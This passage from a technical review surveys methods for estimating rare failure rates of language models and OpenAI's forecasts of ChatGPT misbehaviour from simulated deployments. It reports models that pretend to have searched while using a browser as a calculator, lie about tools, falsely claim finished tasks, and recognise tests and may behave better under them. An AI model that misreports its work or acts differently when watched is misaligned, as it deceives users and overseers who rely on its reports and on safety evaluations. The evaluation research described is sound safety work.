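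These factors overstate the usual error, because Schwarzer and Niekum picked the worst deployment size separately for each model. Their tests were also less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. The direction of the error could change with larger tests. On the smallest Qwen3 model, using a similar offensive-word score and deployments ten times as large as the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't safely correct a forecast knowing only which way the method tends to err on other data.

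### When test and deployment prompts differ

Jones and colleagues always drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and changed only the number of prompts, so they did not test distribution shift. They suggest that developers build tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may start using a model in new ways and that attackers may adapt to it.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried one such shift in the password game. They drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other four, including the optimised prompts. The forecast's average squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

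This shift was large and deliberate, but a shift too small to notice can also ruin the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that the test and deployment distributions can be arbitrarily close, by two standard measures of distance, and yet, for large enough n, the score that one prompt in n exceeds can differ between them by any chosen amount.

The proof starts with a deployment distribution identical to the test distribution, then replaces two prompts in every n with prompts from a much riskier group. If n is a million, 99.9998% of the prompts are unchanged, and comparing a few thousand test prompts with a few thousand real ones would almost never reveal a difference. But a deployment of a million prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one prompt from the riskier group, and that prompt's score can be arbitrarily high. Evidence that test prompts resemble real prompts on average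 is therefore not enough to support a forecast about the riskiest ones.

A tester who can limit how much more common risky prompts are in deployment than in testing can correct the forecast for that shift, though not for ranking noise or a curved tail. Suppose that, for every score above some high threshold, the share of deployment prompts exceeding it is at most ten times the share of test prompts. The tester can then forecast for a deployment ten times as large as the real one. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 1.7% to 6.5%. The limit has to come from knowledge of how people will use the model, and no finite limit holds if deployment includes a risky kind of prompt that the test distribution leaves out.

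Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, can change the probability that the model fails by several orders of magnitude. A test that includes only one wording of each request may therefore miss the riskiest wording.

### Training a model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum try to improve forecasts by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts at random into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. It worked about as well when the test and deployment prompts came from different families, but only because the training included samples of both.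 A gentler version, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, training against a measure can improve the measure without making the model safer. The main version therefore uses only changes that would lower a prompt's risk score. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed that restriction in an earlier version of the training, the forecasts improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their first WildChat runs, the forecasts also improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A model could also learn to reveal the password later in its reply, where a score based on the first word would miss it. They found no such leaks in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model, compared with 170 from the original, and recommend checking trained models with measurements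 not used in training.

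## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Forecasts for a large deployment start from the failure probabilities of individual prompts. Measuring a small probability by direct sampling requires very many answers. Several methods need far fewer, and most of them make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate for this.

### How importance sampling works

In importance sampling, the tester replaces the original distribution p with a proposal distribution q, under which failures are common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely it was under p compared with q:

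estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The sum runs over N draws, f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and p(x)/q(x) is the weight of draw x. A draw can be a prompt or an answer.

Suppose 99% of the prompts in the original distribution are plain requests and 1% are disguised ones. The chatbot never fails on plain requests and fails on 20% of disguised ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.2%. A tester who doesn't know these failure rates draws 1,000 prompts, each equally likely to be plain or disguised, and sees 100 failures, the expected number.

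| Kind of prompt | Original share | Share in the test | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 of 500 |
| Disguised | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 of 500 |

The raw failure rate in the test is 10%, fifty times the true rate. Weighting each of the 100 failures by 0.02 gives an estimate of 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.019 percentage points, and an ordinary test would need about 55,000 prompts to be as precise.

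A test that deliberately favours failures can therefore still give an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate, if the tester knows the weight of every failure drawn and the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution p can. Red teams rarely know these weights, because nobody knows how likely a hand-written attack was under p. The weights also correct only for the skew that the tester introduced, not for any difference between p and the deployment distribution.

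Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of the estimate as

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where μ is the true failure rate, r is the share of proposal draws that fail, and D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in their original proportions, and the variance would be zero. But constructing it would require knowing the failure rate already.

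### When the proposal misses some failures

Suppose the chatbot in the example also fails on 0.1% of plain requests, which raises its overall failure rate to about 0.3%. A tester who draws only disguised requests will estimate 0.2%, no matter how large the test is.

Adding a few plain requests makes the estimate unbiased again, but a single test can still be far off. If plain requests make up 1% of the proposal, each has a weight of 99, and a test of 1,000 prompts includes about ten of them. About 99% of such tests contain no plain failure and give an estimate near 0.2%, which is too low. The other 1% contain one and give an estimate near 10%, which brings the average over many tests up to the true rate.

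Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and explain that a tester can't reliably detect it from the results, because the proposal rarely produces the failures with very large weights. A test that misses these failures can have similar weights on all the failures it does observe, and a narrow error bar.

A common precaution, defensive sampling, takes a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But 1,000 draws include only about 100 from the original distribution, so a kind of failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will probably not appear if the rest of the proposal misses it.

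### Learning where failures are

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested an early method on agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The trained humanoid agent typically fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so a failure predictor had very little to learn from. The researchers instead trained the predictor on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often, and used the predictions to choose risky starting conditions.

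Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under random testing, so they could not be ranked by their raw rates. The predictor helped select a version over three times as reliable as the one random testing would select.

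The method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, a small test will often underestimate the failure rate. They were able to check their results against millions of simulated episodes, but such a check is rarely possible for the systems that most need this kind of method.

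Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead learned a proposal distribution over prompts. They generated mathematics problems from templates with interchangeable names and numbers, so they knew the probability of every problem. Their method draws problems, finds the values that appear in the failures, and makes those values more likely in the next round. It works well when failures are concentrated, as on one template where 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems containing the fraction 2/7.

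The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, when the model's final answer was a majority vote over 16 attempts. With four attempts, the saving on the same template almost disappeared, because a smaller vote removes fewer random errors and a proposal can target only systematic ones. The median saving was a factor of about 4.6 across 17 combinations of model and template, using the most votes tested for each model and a 10% defensive share. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for settings whose 99% intervals had contained the reference rate in nearly all of 100 repeated tests, a selection that a tester without the reference rate couldn't make.

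### A less safe copy of the model

For a fixed prompt, only the answers are random, so the proposal distribution has to be another language model. Angell and colleagues make one by adding a fixed vector to the target model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They keep this modified model close to the original by mixing the two models' next-word probabilities and switching back to the original after the first part of the answer. They tune these adjustments on a tenth of the requests. The method needs access to the model's weights because it changes activations.

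Angell and colleagues showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 313 undisguised requests from StrongREJECT, a public test of refusals. When the models always chose the most probable next word, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

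Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request gave rates that mostly agreed with those from directly sampling 10,000. Overall, it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Angell and colleagues validated their estimates only on requests that produced at least one failure in 10,000 directly sampled answers. This excludes many of the rarest cases and distorts the comparison for others. If a request has a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 but happens to produce a failure in the sample, its direct rate is at least 1 in 10,000, and a correct importance-sampling estimate looks at least ten times too low. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and a direct sample of 10,000 answers could not check them.

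Yang and colleagues estimated even rarer failures by training the copy's weights, without any examples of the failure. A separate score guides the training, while a penalty limits how far the copy moves from the original. To estimate how often an agent gains elevated permissions and deletes important data, for example, the score could reward any delete command. Rewarding harmless deletions is acceptable because the exact definition of failure later filters them out. But if the score leaves out some ways of failing, the copy may rarely produce them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

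The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens and less likely than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training it required. On GPT-2, estimates based on 128 answers each had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in five million. The tested events are easier to define and check than harmful behaviour by an agent.

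### Extrapolating from the less safe copy

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe copy but replaces the weights with a fitted line. Logits are the scores a language model converts into next-word probabilities. The tester mixes the two models' logits at every word, with a share α from the original, so α = 0 gives the less safe copy and α = 1 gives the original. The tester measures how often the mixture complies at several values of α, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate where the rate is below 50%, and extends the line to α = 1. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line predicts a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

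Researchers tried this on Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal behaviour removed. They took HarmBench requests that the original had refused in all 100 attempts and tried to predict which would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. The method separated those requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also did better than importance sampling from the modified copy, although the researchers had not tuned that copy as Angell and colleagues do.

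The test measures only how the predicted rates are ranked, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the result. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it could fail when the original and the copy comply in different ways. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer directly once in a million attempts and inside a story once in 100,000, while the copy almost always answers directly. Mixing in more of the copy makes direct answers common, and a line through those rates could give an estimate of one in a million for the original, less than a tenth of the true total.

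### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer. If the failure begins at level L_K, and lower levels L₁, L₂ and so on lead up to it, then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_K−1)

In a typical version, the tester draws 1,000 samples and sets the first level so that 10% of them reach it. The tester discards the rest, copies the samples that reached the level, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above it, then repeats the process with a higher level. Nine levels of 10% each give a probability of one in a billion. If the samples at each level were independent, 9,000 of them would give a standard error of about 28% of the true rate, and direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples to match that. In practice the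 copies resemble one another, and small random changes may never reach a separate group of failures.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to answers while the model is writing them. The tester starts N answers, each with weight 1/N. At set points, the method groups the partial answers by signs of where they are heading. It then duplicates answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its answers. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that are failures.

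The original model writes every word, so the tester doesn't have to learn a separate proposal distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, although poor groups make it noisier. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, and was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling (0.38 times), as was random grouping (0.18 times).

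The best version found no toxic story in about 3% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same 14,336 answers would find none in about 84%. But the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 times the rate itself. The average estimates of the better versions were within 5% of the reference, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because the reference came from about 13 toxic stories in a million and has a standard error of 28%. By the same efficiency formula, Angell and colleagues' method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling on this prompt, compared with 10- to 20-fold savings in their own tests.

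Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the direct failure rate from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. They then reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. The estimates were about 60% too low for two methods with learned proposals, including Angell and colleagues', because the proposals had targeted only the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures. The weighted ensemble estimates were within 15% of the direct rate.

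### Milestones for rare agent successes

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same problem when an agent almost never completes a harmful task. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones, measuring the success rate for each from a state where the earlier ones are complete, and multiplying the rates. If an agent reaches each of two milestones one time in 20, the estimate for the whole task is 1 in 400. With a budget equal to 100 full runs, the variance of this estimate is just over a tenth of that of the raw success rate, because most full runs fail before the first milestone and provide no information about the second.

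The multiplication is valid only if every successful run passes through the milestones in the expected order. Critics checked this on ten tasks, running each milestone and each full task 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the 97.5% interval estimated from the milestones contained the measured success rate on nine tasks. When runs were scored only on the final answer, the interval excluded the measured rate on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were generally too low.

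The agents had found successful routes that the milestones excluded. They could skip a step, complete steps in a different order, or guess an intermediate answer from a short list. For a dangerous task, these routes matter as much as the planned one, so the method can make an agent look less capable than it is. The method suits tasks whose steps have only one plausible order, such as installing a Bitcoin wallet, creating an account in it and generating an address.

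The estimate also depends on the starting state for each stage. On one task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions made the second stage harder. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate for the whole task to 4.3%, although the agent's measured success rate was 1%.

If an agent can't pass a milestone, the DeepMind method has an expert choose among the agent's proposed actions and converts the amount of help into a probability. Even when the expert always accepts the agent's most probable action, the formula gives each step a probability of one half. Ten trivial steps therefore give an estimate of 1 in 1,024 for a task that the agent might always complete.

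### Estimates from internal activations

Most of these methods need to find a failure before they can estimate its rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that does not. They estimated how often a random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method, quadratic logit decomposition, fits a simple model to the activations just before the language model calculates its token scores:

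1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations for each.
2. Choose a direction in which the activations would have to move to produce the target token.
3. Split each set of activations into a part along that direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
5. Calculate the share of these that would produce the target token.

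With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion without observing the target token. But step 4 treats the two parts as independent, while step 3 only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the token appears only when each part has an extreme value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Treating the parts as independent gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million. The true probability is 1 in 10,000 if the extremes always occur together and zero if they never do.

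In Wu and Hilton's tests, this decomposition did better than direct sampling, but worse than two importance-sampling methods that searched for inputs leading to the target token. Wu and Hilton still saw a need for methods that don't search. For example, a hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given string is practically impossible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate if one treats the output as random.

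In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the same probabilities for the same models with a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the activations. The method scores activations by the target token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative. It draws them from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution, so its estimates can be wrong if that distribution does not match the real activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its largest underestimates to this mismatch.

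For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and estimated zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

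### Scoring estimates when underestimates are worse

To compare these errors, Parulekar and Liu use a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty. If r is the true probability and e the estimate, the loss is

∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error. For any α, the loss is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability. The table gives the loss with ε close to zero, rescaled so that it doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

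| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Squared error penalises a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, but most safety tests should penalise the underestimate more. With α = 2, the rule becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, apart from the constant, and penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

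Which method had the lower loss depended on α. With α = 1.5, splitting did better than the decomposition on two of the three language models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, the decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the decomposition, while one deciding which of many possible failures to investigate might prefer splitting.

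An estimate of zero still adds a very large loss with α = 2. At the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, the loss is about 3,000 when the true probability is one in a billion, so a few zeros can outweigh hundreds of tenfold errors. The reference probabilities are also uncertain at that level, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

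## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT

Researchers checked most of the estimates described so far against larger tests, because they had no records of how the models behaved in real use. OpenAI has such records for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then counted the failures after release. Their forecast is almost a raw failure rate, and they compared it with a curve fitted to results on adversarially chosen prompts.

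### How deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of categories.
4. Have a judge label every reply for each category. The share of failures is the forecast.
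5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

For example, a user asks for help planning a trip, gets an answer and then asks about visas. The simulation keeps both questions and the first answer, and the new model answers the question about visas.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and the other nine included lying about tools and inventing facts. GPT-5 Thinking judged both the simulated and the real replies, so a forecast can match the outcome even if the judge is wrong about both.

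OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and chats with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to this subset of ChatGPT's traffic.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They revised these forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

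### A curve fitted to adversarial prompts

OpenAI tested its models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content on 3.9% of the relevant prompts but in 0.09% of its replies in real use, so the raw test rate would be a very poor forecast.

To convert one rate into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

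log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

OpenAI estimated the line's two parameters, α and β, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test result. Three points are very few for fitting two parameters, and in two of the nine categories the line slopes the wrong way. In one of these, sexual content, the older models that did worse on the test produced less of that content in real use. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so OpenAI forecast a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate rose to 110.2. A tester who looked only at the raw test results would have expected a rise.

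The next table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The "no change" forecast is GPT-5.2's rate in real use.

| Category | Observed | Simulation | Fitted line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
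| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | none | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | none | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | none | 11.0 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the raw results on Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

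The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public announcement of the method, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get when some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

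For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against K failures in N real replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

The researchers averaged the difference in loss between two methods over the categories, then calculated how often the average would favour the simulation at least as strongly if the sign of each category's difference were random. The simulation beat the fitted line in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). It did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66), because its average loss was slightly higher, although it had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories.

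The win over the fitted line is weak evidence. The same comparison gave p = 0.13 with the March forecasts and p = 0.006 with the April ones. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and fixed a programming error that had made the fitted line look worse than it was, and the corrected comparison gave the final figure. They say it should not count as confirmatory.

How the simulation compares with a forecast of no change depends heavily on a few common failures. If a forecast is f times the observed rate θ, its extra loss compared with a perfect forecast is about θ(f − 1 − log f), so the same proportional error adds 60 times as much loss at 300 failures per 100,000 as at 5. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead on average, and leaving out lying about tools would put it much further behind. The extra loss is also almost five times as large for a forecast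 that is ten times too high as for one that is ten times too low, the reverse of the Itakura–Saito loss.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. However, choosing those categories guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories, and a developer can't know before release which group a category will fall into.

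### What smoothing contributed

Williams and colleagues applied Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure and half a pass, to every count they used as a forecast. Without it, a simulation with no failures would give a forecast of zero, and a single real failure would then make the loss infinite. They also smoothed the observed counts when they reported errors as ratios, because a ratio with a zero in it is zero, infinite or undefined. In the preregistered tests, they scored the forecasts against the raw observed counts.

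In a simulation of 200,000 replies, this smoothing hardly changes the forecasts. Adding half a failure to the count raises the rate by 0.25 per 100,000, so a forecast of 36.5 would be about 36.3 without it. That difference is less than 1%, while the real rate of harassment was 74% above the forecast. A large sample of representative prompts has little noise for smoothing to remove, and the remaining error comes mostly from other sources.

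The half failure had far more influence on the fitted line because the Challenging Prompts tests are small. GPT-5.4 never failed the test for non-violent wrongdoing, so its smoothed failure rate came entirely from the added half failure. The line converted this into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate. Laplace smoothing would have given a forecast of about 1.2. None of the four models failed the extremism test, so their smoothed rates could differ only if OpenAI had tested them on different numbers of prompts. Smoothing allowed Williams and colleagues to calculate a forecast of 0.1, but the test contained no information about whether extremism was becoming more common.

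### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 11.0, which is too low by a factor of 3.2.

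Chance can't explain an error this large. In 200,000 replies, the real rate would produce about 70 cases, and the forecast rate about 3.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment as well as on the older prompts from GPT-5.2's. If A is the simulated rate on its own prompts, then

forecast/observed = (A/observed) × (forecast/A)

The first factor compares simulated and real replies to prompts from the same deployment, so it measures how closely the simulation reproduces ChatGPT. The second changes only the prompts and keeps the model and the simulation fixed. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

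The largest error from changed prompts in any category was a factor of about 2.5, so an unfaithful simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. A tester could not have found the problem by collecting more prompts or fitting a better curve to the simulated results.

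OpenAI now tries to cancel such errors by comparing one simulation with another. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, compares simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5. The ratio between the two models' failure rates is still right if the simulation halves both rates, but it is wrong if the simulation changes only the new model's rate.

The report also shows how much of the error is sampling noise. With ten failures in the simulation and ten in real use, the two rates can differ by a factor of about two by chance alone. With a hundred failures in each, they can differ by a factor of about 1.3. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own prompts, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, which was mostly consistent with noise. For misaligned behaviour it was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI could not fairly check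 its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and online services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and services could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

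Changed prompts were a smaller problem in this study, but all the forecasts were for successive models in one series. Failure rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, and warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

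### Public conversations as a shifted test set

Outside testers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Volunteers had those conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so this test data differs from current use in known ways. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. By the rule of three, a sample of that size can easily miss failures rarer than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

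Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time. They are therefore accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but often not to choose between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger in six categories linked to work with tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat is of little use for forecasting these, because few of the sampled conversations involve tools and about two thirds have at most two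 user messages. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real one, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

### When a model can recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could tell in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that the conversation was a test of its alignment and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

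| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

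The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as questions written like an exam. A recognisable test can still give the right answer, because a model may behave the same way whether or not it notices that it is being tested. But the monitors judged that awareness of being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

If behaviour does change, no curve fitted to the test results alone can correct for it. Suppose a model recognises a share g of the test prompts, fails at rate a when it recognises a test, and fails at rate b when it doesn't. Then

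failure rate on the test = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Real conversations rarely look like tests, so the failure rate in real use is close to b, the rate on prompts the model does not recognise as tests. If the model recognises every test prompt, g is 1 and every value of b fits the results equally well. After 1,000 recognised prompts with no failures, Jeffreys smoothing gives an estimate of 0.05%, whether the model would fail on 0.01% of real prompts or on 10%. A larger test only makes the estimate of a, the failure rate on recognised prompts, more precise. Partial pooling, item response theory and importance sampling have the same limitation if all their data come from recognised tests.

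Records of real use can help. A curve like the one for Challenging Prompts can correct for a gap between a and b if the gap is the same for new and older models. That may not hold for newer models, because they mention being tested more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Using a realistic source of prompts was therefore not enough to keep these simulations from looking like tests.

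In that simulation, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. This is some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models often suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulations. Misbehaviour may also be more likely in these situations, in which case leaving them out would make the estimated failure rate too low.

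Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found far more awareness of being tested in its own tests of Astra. The model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

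### Failures too rare for the simulation

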